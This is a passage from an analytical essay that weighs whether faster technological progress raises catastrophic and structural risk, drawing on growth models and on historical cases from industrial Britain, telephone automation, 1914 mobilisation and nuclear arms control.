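Without the backlog, the total is lowest near *v* = 4.5, where the two terms are equal. At that speed, the chance of a catastrophe is about 4.4%, compared with 10% at today's speed. At *v* = 20 the total is back to 0.105, its value at today's speed, so moving 20 times faster is as dangerous as continuing at the present pace. With the backlog, the safest speed is about 1.4, and tripling today's speed makes a catastrophe more likely.

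Even without a backlog, the safest speed may be slower than today's. If existing dangers were a hundred times smaller, it would be about 0.45 times today's speed. Trammell's guess is that existing dangers carry a risk of 0.8% a century and current research adds 0.2%. If the research risk rose with the square of speed, the safest speed would be twice today's. Total risk would then fall from 1% to 0.8%, but at four times today's speed it would be back to 1%. So the December 2025 finding that the safest growth rate is positive rules out complete stagnation as the safest option, but it does not establish whether speeding up or slowing down would be safer.

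### When a backlog raises the total

Having more problems open at once does not necessarily raise the total danger. In the earlier case, four new problems arise each year and 20 are open at any time. Over the 100 years of progress, that makes 400 problems and 2,000 problem-years. At triple speed, 60 are open at once, but the same progress takes a third as long, so the total is still 2,000 problem-years. If each open problem adds the same danger every year, tripling the speed leaves the total danger unchanged, as it does when ζ equals 1.

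The total rises if problems make each other worse. For example, a cyberattack on hospitals is more dangerous during an epidemic. Twenty open problems form 190 pairs, while 60 form 1,770, more than nine times as many. If the danger comes from pairs, tripling the speed makes each year about nine times as dangerous. The same change takes a third as many years, so the total is about three times as high. The second term in the invented example behaves this way.

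Limited capacity has a similar effect. If institutions can close at most five problems a year and 12 arrive, the 400 problems stay open for an average of about 23 years, or more than 9,000 problem-years in total. Society still passes through the new technologies in a third of the time, but the problems they caused stay in the queue.

Anyone arguing for slowing down therefore needs to show that problems interact or that institutions are near their limits. This is a stronger claim than saying there would be more problems, but people can check it. They can measure whether an approvals office takes longer over each application when applications increase, and whether crises in one field use up the staff and money needed in another.

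### Technologies that speed up unevenly

The case for speed depends even more on what accelerates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result covers only the case where everything that affects the hazard speeds up equally. They give a counterexample in which safety improves on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. The hazard is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is calendar time.

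If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the hazard adds up to 2 over all future time, and society has about a 14% chance of surviving. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5 instead, the total hazard grows without limit, and a catastrophe is certain. Faster growth removes the chance of survival here because the safety factor follows the same schedule in both cases.

That is an extreme form of asymmetric acceleration. The model's main result therefore does not cover a world where tools speed up research but treaties, elections and training take as long as ever. The counterexample does not prove that such a world is doomed either, because part of its safety would come from technology, including better vaccines and sensors. The risk depends on how much of our protection improves with technology and how much needs calendar time.

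The same point applies to an objection in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, where one participant doubted that society should hurry if the danger is low today and a very high peak lies ahead. In the simple model, the height of the peak doesn't matter, because society has to cross it anyway and a quick crossing is safer. But if people can use the years before the peak to prepare, hurrying leaves them less time to do so. Gan notes that extra time before advanced AI is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection. Acemoglu and Lensman have studied how fast to adopt a technology while people are still learning about its harms.

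Narrow tools would also speed up some fields much more than others. If software can design a new organism in a day but a vaccine still needs a long trial, biology could become more dangerous even though organism design and vaccine development are both advancing. Leigh describes risk as a balance between dangerous capability and defensive capacity, and argues that markets reward dangerous capability more because safeguards also benefit rivals and future generations.

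This suggests speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones, a policy known as differential technological development. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that this policy doesn't have to slow science as a whole, since researchers could put more effort into goals other than acceleration. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research.

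People can choose the wrong technology to hold back, however. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post, gives the example of the movement against nuclear power. Its members did not campaign for coal, but demand for electricity kept growing, so delaying nuclear plants led to more coal-burning. The example is a good warning that the rest of society keeps changing when one technology is blocked. It is weaker evidence about slowing all technology at once, because the harm came from what people used instead.

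### Shulman's objection about coordination

The wealth argument also assumes that somebody makes sensible decisions for everyone. The researcher Carl Shulman, whom another participant quoted in the discussion under Aschenbrenner's post, objected that this assumes away "approximately all of the problem". A planner acting for the whole world would never pay to drop nuclear bombs on it, so by that reasoning there should be no nuclear arsenals. The planner would also have prepared properly for a new coronavirus after SARS. Real governments represent only a fraction of the people at risk, and politicians think about their own terms of office.

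Some kinds of bad policy barely weaken the model's conclusion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner already allow for a planner who cares little about the distant future. With the numbers in their main illustration, the equations imply that a country counting only a twentieth of the worldwide loss would eventually accept about 11 times as much hazard as one counting all of it. But that hazard would still fall as the country grew richer, so faster growth could help in the long run.

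An arms race is a more serious problem. Shulman pointed out that countries may spend money on dangerous technologies because they fear conquest, however rich they are. If two rivals both become richer, each can afford more weapons as well as more safety, and neither may dare to choose safety unless the other does too. This risk is structural because replacing one government with a more careful one would not remove its rival's weapons. In that case, more wealth would not reduce the danger unless the rivals also reached an agreement.

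Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their simplest result does not assume a planner. If the hazard depends only on technology and eventually falls, faster progress still lowers the total risk. They also accept that policy may be far from optimal, citing later work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley, and that bad policy could reverse the effect of acceleration. But they argue that slowing down would reduce the total risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting.

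This reply is convincing about occasional bad decisions but not about a permanent arms race. If nobody ever controls the rivalry and the hazard keeps rising with technology, a catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances, but a slower society can expect to last longer. A slower society also has more years to negotiate an end to the rivalry. Faster change helps only if it makes an agreement easier or brings it sooner, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model doesn't include negotiations.

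Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a different model and find that bursts of growth raise the hazard of extinction if nobody reduces the risks. Their model describes a world run by transformative AI, so the finding is only indirect evidence about narrow tools. But the effect of speed again depends on whether anyone responds to the danger.

### Thorstad's objection about the time of perils

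Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that the danger can eventually fall towards zero. People who believe that humanity is passing through a short, unusually dangerous period call it a "time of perils". The philosopher David Thorstad objected that they had mostly asserted this without defending it strongly. In the same paper, which Harris (2023) outlines in *Summary*, he criticised Aschenbrenner's early model. In that model consumption caused the danger, but the worst risks plausibly come from technology itself, and a society that can choose to consume less cannot easily forget how to make a pathogen.

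The 2024 version addresses the second criticism by making the hazard depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new model is robust to it. The Kuznets curve at least gives a reason why a time of perils might end. But the curve requires β to be greater than α, which means that a society must always be able to offset the danger of new technology by spending the extra wealth on safety. Otherwise, the hazard falls only if consumption falls too.

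The assumption is reasonable for some dangers, since a rich country can replace its coal plants or improve its hospitals. It is less reasonable for a technology that would let a few people cause enormous damage cheaply, because the cost of defending everyone might grow faster than the economy. The model shows how wealth could end the time of perils, but it cannot predict which kind of technology will come next.

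### Harms from which people recover

Most structural harms are not existential. A society can rebuild after losing an industry or suffering a banking crisis, and it may go through many such shocks. The formula e^(−*X*) concerns a disaster that can happen only once, so it fits these cases poorly.

Suppose that new technology closes a town's main employer every 30 years, and that the town takes ten years to recover. A worker with a 40-year career will live through one or two closures. If technology advances three times as fast and recovery still takes ten years, the worker will live through about four, with each closure coming just as the town has recovered from the last. A given amount of progress still causes the same number of closures, but three times as much progress now happens during a career. The worker could also benefit from the extra progress, though the benefits might go mostly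 to people in other towns.

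## Industrial Britain and later automation as evidence

Britain's Industrial Revolution (about 1770 to the mid-nineteenth century) is the best-studied case of technology changing faster than institutions could adapt. Spinning machines, cheaper iron and eventually steam power changed where millions of people worked and lived. People could stop any of these machines, so the harm that followed did not come from losing control of them. Historians still disagree about how large the harm was and how much of it the technology caused.

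### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels published a book about English workers who stayed poor while their employers grew rich. The economic historian Robert Allen thinks national statistics largely support Engels. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (what a wage could buy) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

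Nobody measured national output at the time, so these figures are reconstructions. Allen interpolated between the historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley's estimates of output for 1760, 1780, 1801, 1831 and 1860, which makes growth look smoother than it was. For wages he used Charles Feinstein's series for manual workers, which divides average earnings by the cost of living. He added 14% to cover salaried and self-employed people. He calculated profits by subtracting wages and rents from output, so any underestimate of wages overstates profits. He estimated that the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth.

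Allen argues that the new technology needed a great deal of capital. Workers could produce more with the new machines, but somebody had to pay for the machines, the factories and the houses around them. Extra workers were a poor substitute for equipment, so its owners could claim a larger share of income. They saved and invested part of it. By mid-century the country had built up enough capital for wages to rise with productivity.

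If Allen is right, the pause was an institutional lag in a market. The market adjusted without legislation, but this took about 40 years. A child who entered a mill at ten in 1800 was about 50 before wages began to keep up. Allen also argues that incomes had to shift towards owners because nobody would otherwise have financed the investment. This argument depends on his assumption that people save only from property income.

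### The dispute over wages

A modest change in the wage series could remove most of the pause. Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) found that the standard of living of an average working-class family improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s, after allowing for unemployment, family size and the costs of living in towns.

Gregory Clark is the best-known optimist. *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005) uses the wages of building workers, and Clark's work on this period implies that workers gained more than capitalists did. Much of his disagreement with Feinstein is about prices. In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen compared their price indices and built a new one from the best parts of each, which was much closer to Feinstein's. He found that even Clark's figures show a pause, though a weaker one.

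Most wage records give pay by the day, so historians have to guess how many days people worked. In *Unreal Wages?*, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf avoided the guess by collecting the pay of men hired by the year. They concluded that earlier work had underestimated the length of the working year during the Industrial Revolution. Their series rises faster than Feinstein's, but a labourer who earns more by working more days has gained less than the increase in his income.

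Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, gathered the competing estimates and corrected one of Allen's:

| Estimate | Growth from 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, as Allen gave it | 46% |
| Output per worker, as Crafts corrected it | 39% |
| Real earnings, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real earnings, with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real earnings, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
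| Real earnings, Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher wage series. With the figures he favours, wages lag output by about 20 percentage points instead of 34.

He is more sceptical about whether capitalists gained at workers' expense. Suppose a weaver's output doubles, the price of cloth halves, and the weaver's wage and the price of bread stay the same. The employer's revenue and wage bill are unchanged, so labour's share of income is also unchanged. But the weaver is hardly better off, because most of the wage goes on food and rent. The gain goes to people who buy cloth, and many buyers of British cloth were abroad.

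One should therefore compare wages with the price of what workers made to calculate labour's share, and with the price of what they bought to calculate their standard of living. Allen had only the prices of what workers bought. Using newer figures for the prices of what they made, Crafts found that labour's share of national income rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 59.2% in 1840. The share going to profits rose from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but landowners' share fell by about as much.

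Workers' living standards probably lagged behind output for decades, though by less than in the best-known figures. It is much less certain that the difference went to industrialists.

### How much of this the machines caused

Population growth is the main rival explanation. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) estimated how far English wages fell when the population grew, using evidence that includes the Black Death, when population fell and wages rose. They attribute the pause in wage growth to rapid population growth. Allen's model partly supports this explanation. When he ran it without population growth, the lag in wages almost disappeared, but when he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, inequality did not rise at all. Population growth alone cannot explain the timing, because the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were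 rising strongly.

The same evidence suggests that workers would also have been poor without industry. Between 1770 and 1820 the British population grew by 1.13% a year. According to Crafts, the older economy could support growth of less than 0.5% a year without wages falling, and the extra people would have cut real wages by about 25%. Instead, wages rose by about 12%. The comparison is imperfect, since industrial work may itself have encouraged earlier marriage and larger families, but it makes it hard to blame machines for all the poverty of the 1830s.

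Some groups did suffer badly from particular machines. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap and plentiful, which at first greatly benefited handloom weavers. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, but was back to 75 pence by 1830. The number of weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 by 1850. The power loom eventually destroyed the trade, but pay was already falling while the number of weavers still grew, so competition among them must have caused some of the decline. On farms, threshing machines took away the winter work of many labourers, who smashed the machines in the "Captain Swing" riots of the early 1830s.

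These losses happened while growth was very slow by modern standards. British output per worker grew by a little under 0.4% a year from 1770 to 1830. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to that growth between 1800 and 1830, half a century after James Watt's patent. American output per hour has grown by roughly 2% a year since the Second World War, yet the United States has plainly not suffered far more than Georgian Britain did, so the general pace of change does not determine the harm. Richer countries with better institutions can absorb faster change, at least up to a point, though we cannot tell from the British evidence where that point is.

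Life in some places also changed faster than the national average. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only about one worker in eight. But Manchester, where many of those workers lived, grew from about 75,000 people in 1801 to more than 300,000 in 1851.

### Death in the industrial towns

Wages are a poor measure of what it was like to live in such a town. In the 1840s William Farr, the statistician at the General Register Office, calculated that life expectancy at birth was 45 years in rural Surrey, 37 in London and 26 in Liverpool. The historian Simon Szreter and his colleague Graham Mooney later estimated that life expectancy in the largest provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s. In the 1840s it was still only about 30, compared with about 41 for England and Wales as a whole. Civil registration of deaths began only in 1837, so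 the evidence for the 1820s comes from very few places, and the fall is much less well established than the low level in the 1840s.

Szreter summed up his view in the title of a 1997 article as a sequence of disruption, deprivation, disease and death, but he does not think growth has to end this way. *Health, Economy, State and Society in Modern Britain* argues that growth creates the means for better health but also upsets the arrangements that used to protect people, and that only politics can turn the new wealth into health. Migrants came to the towns for higher wages, which did not protect them from dirty water. Church of England parish registers missed a growing share of townspeople because they were Catholics or Protestants outside the Church. Many of the poor also avoided the authorities, even when in need, because they feared being sent back to their home parish.

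The harm was structural in a fairly strict sense. Clean water and sewers were expensive, and a reform of 1835 had put town government in the hands of small property owners, who voted to keep spending low because their local taxes would have paid for the work. A mayor who insisted on building sewers would probably have lost the next election, and the sewers would not have been built. Towns also had little legal power to borrow. According to Szreter's *Health and Wealth*, this deadlock lasted for more than half a century after the Napoleonic Wars and broke only after Parliament widened the municipal vote in 1869. Joseph Chamberlain, a manufacturer who became mayor of Birmingham, could then win working-class support for a large building programme. Large employers also stood to gain from healthier workers.

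This argument about democracy is unusual because it holds that one extension of the vote made things worse and the next made them better. The timing fits, since life expectancy in the big cities rose to about 38 in the 1870s and 42 in the 1890s. But real wages were also rising, and well-fed people resist many infections better. Szreter has long disputed that better food explains most of the fall in deaths. His case is strongest for the earlier period, when industrial towns offered higher wages than the countryside but were still deadlier.

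Even at its worst, the crisis did not threaten the survival of British society. Great Britain's population nearly doubled between 1801 and 1851. Living standards later rose far above anything in the pre-industrial past, though too late to help people who had died during the crisis, such as children in Liverpool in 1841. According to Econlib's account of the debate, economists now argue about when industry made ordinary people better off, not whether it did.

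### How long the responses took

Any starting date for these lags is debatable. Doctors investigated a fever at a cotton mill near Manchester in 1784 and blamed conditions there, which makes that year a reasonable start for child labour in the mills. For sewage, the first cholera epidemic reached most of the country in 1832. Counting from those dates gives:

| Problem | First national law | Working response | Delay |
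|---|---|---|---|
| Child labour in textile mills | 1802 | 1833, when a new act provided inspectors | 49 years |
| Sewage in provincial towns | 1848 | 1870s, when heavy spending began | About 40 years |
| Sewage in London | 1848 | 1865, when the main new sewers opened | 33 years |

These delays are somewhat shorter than the half-century Ogburn found for American workers' compensation, but they could easily be longer if measured by stricter standards. The 1833 Factory Act provided only four inspectors for the whole country and covered only textile mills. Parliament limited women and older children in those mills to ten hours a day in 1847, and brought most other factories under similar rules in 1867. London's builders did not finish the last parts of the new sewer system until about 1875.

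Little of the delay was due to ignorance. By the early 1840s the General Register Office was publishing death rates town by town, and officials were calling many of the deaths preventable. In the provincial towns, noticing the problem took about ten years and agreeing on a response took another 30. Agreement came much faster in London. In the hot summer of 1858 the stench of the Thames reached the Houses of Parliament, and members took 18 days to pass a bill to pay for new sewers. Engineers then took seven years to open the main system.

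Some responses went in the wrong direction. Since the reign of Elizabeth I, English parishes had taxed property to support the poor. In 1834 Parliament made this relief much harsher, and by Szreter's account spending on it fell from about 2% of national income to 1%. This cut to the country's main form of social insurance came in the decade when death rates in the industrial towns were probably at their highest. The reformers sincerely believed that generous relief made people idle, so a faster Parliament would have made the same change sooner. The word "lag" does not fit this case, because it suggests that institutions are heading for the right answer and only need time.

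A 40-year delay would be far more serious if research were faster. If technology advanced three times as fast and institutions still took 40 years to respond, technology would change as much during the delay as it previously did in 120 years. Modern regulators usually respond faster, and the earlier backlog calculation allowed them five years. But they are fastest when they already have the legal powers, staff and money, all of which the Victorian towns had to acquire.

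### Polanyi and the pace of enclosure

The economic historian Karl Polanyi gave the classic argument that the speed of change matters in itself. In *The Great Transformation* (1944) he wrote that the rate of change is often as important as its direction, and that governments may be able to influence the rate even when they cannot alter the direction. He judged the rate of change against the rate at which people could adjust. A farm labourer who loses a livelihood needs time to find another, and if too many lose theirs at once, there may be no other work to find. Polanyi's argument is close to the idea of asymmetric acceleration.

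His example was enclosure, in which landowners fenced off fields and commons that villagers had used together. Polanyi accepted that enclosure raised the value of the land. But he thought England escaped serious damage in the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries only because the Crown slowed the process, through laws against depopulating villages and commissions to enforce them. Later historians had treated those laws as failures because they didn't stop enclosure, but Polanyi argued that a policy of delay succeeds if it gives people more time.

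The dates support him up to a point. The historian J. R. Wordie estimated in 1983 that landowners enclosed only about 2% of England in the sixteenth century, when the Crown opposed them, and about 24% in the seventeenth, when royal opposition collapsed. But Parliament kept passing new laws against enclosure, which suggests that landowners ignored the old ones, and the profits from sheep also affected how much they wanted to enclose. It is therefore hard to tell how much policy slowed enclosure.

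The seventeenth century is a bigger difficulty for Polanyi's view that the speed of enclosure did the damage. Enclosure was fastest in that century, yet deaths from famine ceased in England. Szreter credits this partly to poor relief, which had become effective across the country. A labourer who lost access to land could count on some support while looking for work. A landowner who dismissed labourers might have to help pay for their families, and so had a reason to enclose only where the gain was large.

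The last great wave of enclosure, which Parliament authorised from the middle of the eighteenth century, did not empty the countryside either. Allen rejects Marx's claim that it drove workers off the land, and points out that poor relief paid men to stay. Szreter, following the economic historian Peter Solar, thinks that relief made people readier to move, since they no longer needed a plot of land for security. Each may be right about a different period. In either case, the history of enclosure is better evidence for cushioning people against change than for slowing change down. Polanyi's comparison between the rate of change and the rate of adjustment still holds, because poor relief works by giving people longer to adjust.

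### The telephone operators

Historians cannot observe how Britain's industrial towns would have developed without factories. The automation of American telephone exchanges comes closer to an experiment because it reached different cities at different times. In the early twentieth century, telephone operators connected calls by hand, and the job was among the most common for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the national network.

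In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used those differences in timing to compare how young women's work changed after a city's conversion with how it changed over the same years in cities that had not yet converted. National events such as the Great Depression affected both groups, so their effects largely cancel out. The method assumes that AT&T did not choose cities where young women's prospects were about to change for some other reason.

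The researchers studied the women who already worked as operators separately from the girls who would have become operators a few years later. They could use the complete census for the girls, but they had to find the existing operators again after ten years. Many of these women had married and changed their names, so the researchers linked their records using family trees compiled by genealogists.

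Automation eliminated most operators' jobs, but it did not reduce the overall employment of later cohorts of young women. Office jobs and service jobs, such as restaurant work, grew enough to replace the lost ones, and some were new kinds of work. But women who were operators at the time were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paid occupations or not working at all than operators in cities without the new switches.

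The operator case is much stronger causal evidence than the British wage series, but it shows a smaller harm. It covers only one occupation, during a period when office work was expanding quickly. If several kinds of office work had shrunk at once, the next cohort might have had no other jobs to take. Operators were also mostly young, and many would have left within a few years anyway, so automating an occupation with lifelong careers could leave far more people stranded.

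This automation was also slow. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, report that inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, AT&T began to adopt it widely only in the late 1910s, and replacing the operators took nearly a century in all. Slow automation protects existing workers because employers can shrink an occupation by not replacing people who leave. If an occupation's workers are spread evenly over 40-year careers, its jobs disappear steadily over 40 years, and nobody new joins, retirement accounts for every lost job. If the jobs disappear three times as fast, in a little over 13 years, only a third of the workers will have retired, and the other two-thirds will lose their jobs in mid-career.

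## Railways, nuclear weapons and the time left for decisions

Automating the telephone exchanges took decades, but leaders in an international crisis may have only days or minutes to act, and technology can shorten that time further. Railways did so before the First World War, and nuclear missiles did so after the Second. People stayed in command of both, and the danger did not depend on the machines malfunctioning.

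### How railways made delay costly

In 1914 the continental European powers kept only part of their armies in uniform. If war threatened, they would call up reservists, multiply their strength within about two weeks and send the men to the frontier by rail. Ham's *War by train timetable* cites the historian David Stevenson's figure of 10,000 trains for France alone. So many trains had to share the same lines that staff officers could not easily change one part of the timetable without upsetting the rest.

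A country that mobilized late might meet the enemy while its own troops were still on the way. Joseph Joffre, the head of the French army, warned his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, quotes many such warnings and estimates how much a country could actually gain by mobilizing first. Countries usually noticed their rivals' secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and took a day or two to respond, so a government could gain two to four days at most, or 20 to 48 miles at Joffre's rate.

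Van Evera argues that the reward for moving first depends on how secretly a country can prepare, how much its preparations would shift the balance of forces, and how much territory that shift would win or save. If any of these is negligible, nobody gains by going first. In 1914, machine guns, barbed wire and the railways themselves helped defenders more than attackers, but most leaders believed that attackers had a large advantage, so they thought a few days could decide the war. So the pressure to hurry came partly from the technology and partly from this false belief.

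Germany's plan depended most on speed. Its generals expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Russia had more men but needed longer to assemble them, so the German army would defeat France within weeks and then turn east. If Russia began preparing first, each day that Germany waited reduced the head start its plan relied on.

### From the ultimatum to the war

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia but took until 23 July to send it an ultimatum. After that, events moved quickly. On the night of 25 July, Russia, which supported Serbia, secretly began measures that would help it mobilise later. German intelligence received its first reports of them the next morning and was sure of them by the afternoon of 27 July. France began similar measures, and the Germans seem to have taken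 about two days to discover them.

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia's leaders announced that they would mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone, partly as a warning. Their generals then told them that no plan for this existed, and that improvising one would disrupt the railways and obstruct any later mobilisation against Germany. The leaders believed they had to either mobilise fully or back down, and on 30 July they ordered full mobilisation. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently hoped to keep the order secret, but the next morning the German ambassador came to his ministry with one of the red posters calling up reservists.

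Berlin had reliable confirmation at 11.45 that morning and ordered preliminary mobilisation an hour and a quarter later. Full mobilisation followed on 1 August. Other countries could mobilise and then wait, but the German plan combined mobilisation with an attack. Troops had to seize the Belgian railway junction at Liège before the Belgians could defend it or destroy its bridges and tunnels. The generals had kept this so secret that even the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not know. When the Kaiser asked to send the army only against Russia, his chief of staff replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men. By the night of 4 August, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia, France and Britain were at war, ten days after Russia's first secret measures.

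Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, later wrote that he had felt unable to ask Russia not to mobilise, because mobilising did not seem an unreasonable precaution. But Russia's war plans called for an offensive, so it could not prepare purely for defence. Its mobilisation therefore looked to Germany like the start of an invasion, even though Russia saw it as a precaution.

### Whether the timetables caused the war

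The historian A. J. P. Taylor made the best-known case that railways led to war in 1914. According to The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, he argued that a country could not halt its mobilisation plan without wrecking it and losing an opportunity that might not return. The same source also gives the opposing view that Europe's conflicting alliances caused the war and railways were only a catalyst. Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, likewise thinks that railways did not lead directly to war, but that they sped up competition between states.

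Governments could give up time when they had a reason to. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* says that in the last days before the war, they cared more about appearing to fight in self-defence than about striking suddenly. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, kept his troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no stray incident could make France look like the aggressor. Even the Prussian war minister seemed content at one point for Germany to mobilise two or three days after Russia, since Germany would still finish first.

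Van Evera calls the role of Russia's inflexible plans "overblown". He argues that Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned that Russia was mobilising against Austria-Hungary, before it knew of the full mobilisation. If so, more flexible Russian plans would not have kept the peace. He also cites evidence that generals in both countries exaggerated how hard it was to change their plans.

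*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) includes a different account of the same hours, by the historian Marc Trachtenberg. He points out that news of Russia's partial mobilisation made Bethmann Hollweg reverse his policy. At three in the morning on 30 July, Bethmann Hollweg demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. The next day Grey was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would not help them if they refused a reasonable German proposal. By then Berlin had learned of Russia's full mobilisation, and it was too late. Trachtenberg largely agrees that the mobilisation cut off diplomacy, but he adds that the governments only became interested in a settlement because the danger of war was real.

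Two other scholars in the same discussion, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, think Germany's intentions mattered far more than mobilisation timetables. Copeland argues that Germany wanted a continental war before Russia grew too strong, so the order in which countries mobilised is a distraction. If he is right, another month of diplomacy might only have postponed the war. The risk would also have been much less structural than the railway explanation implies, since a different government in Berlin could have prevented the war.

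Historians have argued about this for more than a century. The evidence supports the fairly modest claim that the railways made a limited show of force look impossible and left governments that were already willing to take risks with only a few days to find a way out, but did not make anyone want a war.

### Nuclear weapons and the treaties that followed

Railways had existed for more than 80 years by 1914. Nuclear weapons went from a laboratory discovery to military use in less than seven. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found evidence in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945. Many people understood the danger at once. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb in 1949. The main agreements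 took much longer:

| Agreement | Date of signing | Time since Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow | June 1963 | 18 years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | 18 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | 23 years |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | May 1972 | 27 years |

Some of these need a later starting point than Hiroshima. A hotline became urgent only in the late 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union could reach each other with missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took almost 12 hours to reach Washington in readable form. The two governments moved quickly only after this near-disaster, agreeing on the hotline eight months later.

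The treaties also dealt with only part of the problem. The Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground explosions, and the number of warheads worldwide kept rising until 1986, when it reached about 70,000.

### What President Kennedy did with thirteen days

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy's advisers showed him photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. That day they mostly discussed bombing the sites. Over the following days the group considered other options, and Kennedy settled on a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

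This record supports Robert Kennedy's remark, quoted in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a riskier choice. An air strike was the most likely choice on the first day, and the military wanted to follow it with an invasion. American intelligence did not know that the Soviet force in Cuba had more than 40,000 troops and dozens of short-range nuclear weapons to use against a landing.

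The remark is still one participant's opinion about something that never happened, and he had reason to think well of his brother's deliberations. Soviet crews also used the time to get more missiles ready, and the most dangerous day was probably 27 October, the twelfth day of the crisis. Kennedy could deliberate for most of a week only because the Soviet government did not know that he had found the sites, whereas in July 1914 the hope of secrecy had encouraged governments to hurry.

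### Three close calls

On 27 October American destroyers were trying to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface near Cuba, and dropped small practice charges as a signal. The Americans had told Moscow what the signal meant, but the Soviet captains said the message never reached them. B-59 had no contact with Moscow and carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. According to an officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on the submarine, talked him out of it. Other veterans doubt that the captain came so close to firing. The charges would have been a reasonable precaution if everyone had understood them, but they sounded like an attack to the men inside the submarine.

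On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system, and its computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Crews prepared bombers and missiles, and fighter aircraft took off. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, faced a similar alarm on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. He told his superiors it was a malfunction, because he distrusted the new system and reasoned that the United States would hardly start a war with five missiles. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines.

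The two false alarms were dangerous because there was so little time to check them, although the technical faults behind them look like plain accidents. A warning system that occasionally fails is not very dangerous if people have a day to check it. But a missile can cross between the two countries in about 30 minutes, and leaders may have less than ten of those minutes to decide. More careful technicians would have prevented the 1979 error, but officers would have had just as little time to check the next one.

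### Removing the reward for moving first

Ham compares the decision to send the first train in 1914 with pressing the nuclear button, except that the train would bring war within days and the button almost instantly. The comparison is right about speed, but nuclear weapons can also reduce the advantage of acting quickly. From 1960 the United States kept missiles on submarines that an enemy could not find, and the Soviet Union later did the same. This gave each a secure second strike. In Van Evera's terms, a surprise attack then no longer shifts the balance enough to matter, so striking first brings no advantage.

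Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, argued that nuclear deterrence makes leaders so cautious that the spread of nuclear weapons might even be a good thing. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly on a large scale after 1945, despite many disputes. But deterrence is much better at restraining a leader who understands the situation than one who believes that enemy missiles are already in the air. Submarines should have let both countries wait until they were certain they were under attack. Yet both also kept hundreds of missiles on land, ready to launch within minutes because an attack might destroy them before they could be used.

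Missile defence can bring the pressure back. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield would hardly help if the other country launched all its missiles. But if the country with the shield struck first and destroyed 900 of the other's missiles, it could stop the remaining 100. The other country would therefore have good reason to see the shield as preparation for an attack, and in a crisis it might fire before it lost the ability to do so.

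The ABM Treaty dealt with this problem by limiting each country to two defended sites, reduced to one in 1974, with 100 interceptors at each. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite it as a case where rivals held off the destabilising effects of a new technology, "at least for a while". It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The treaty shows that two enemies can reduce first-move pressure without much trust if each can check what the other is doing. The two countries could check because satellites let them count large missile sites from space, so new technology was part of the remedy as well as the problem.

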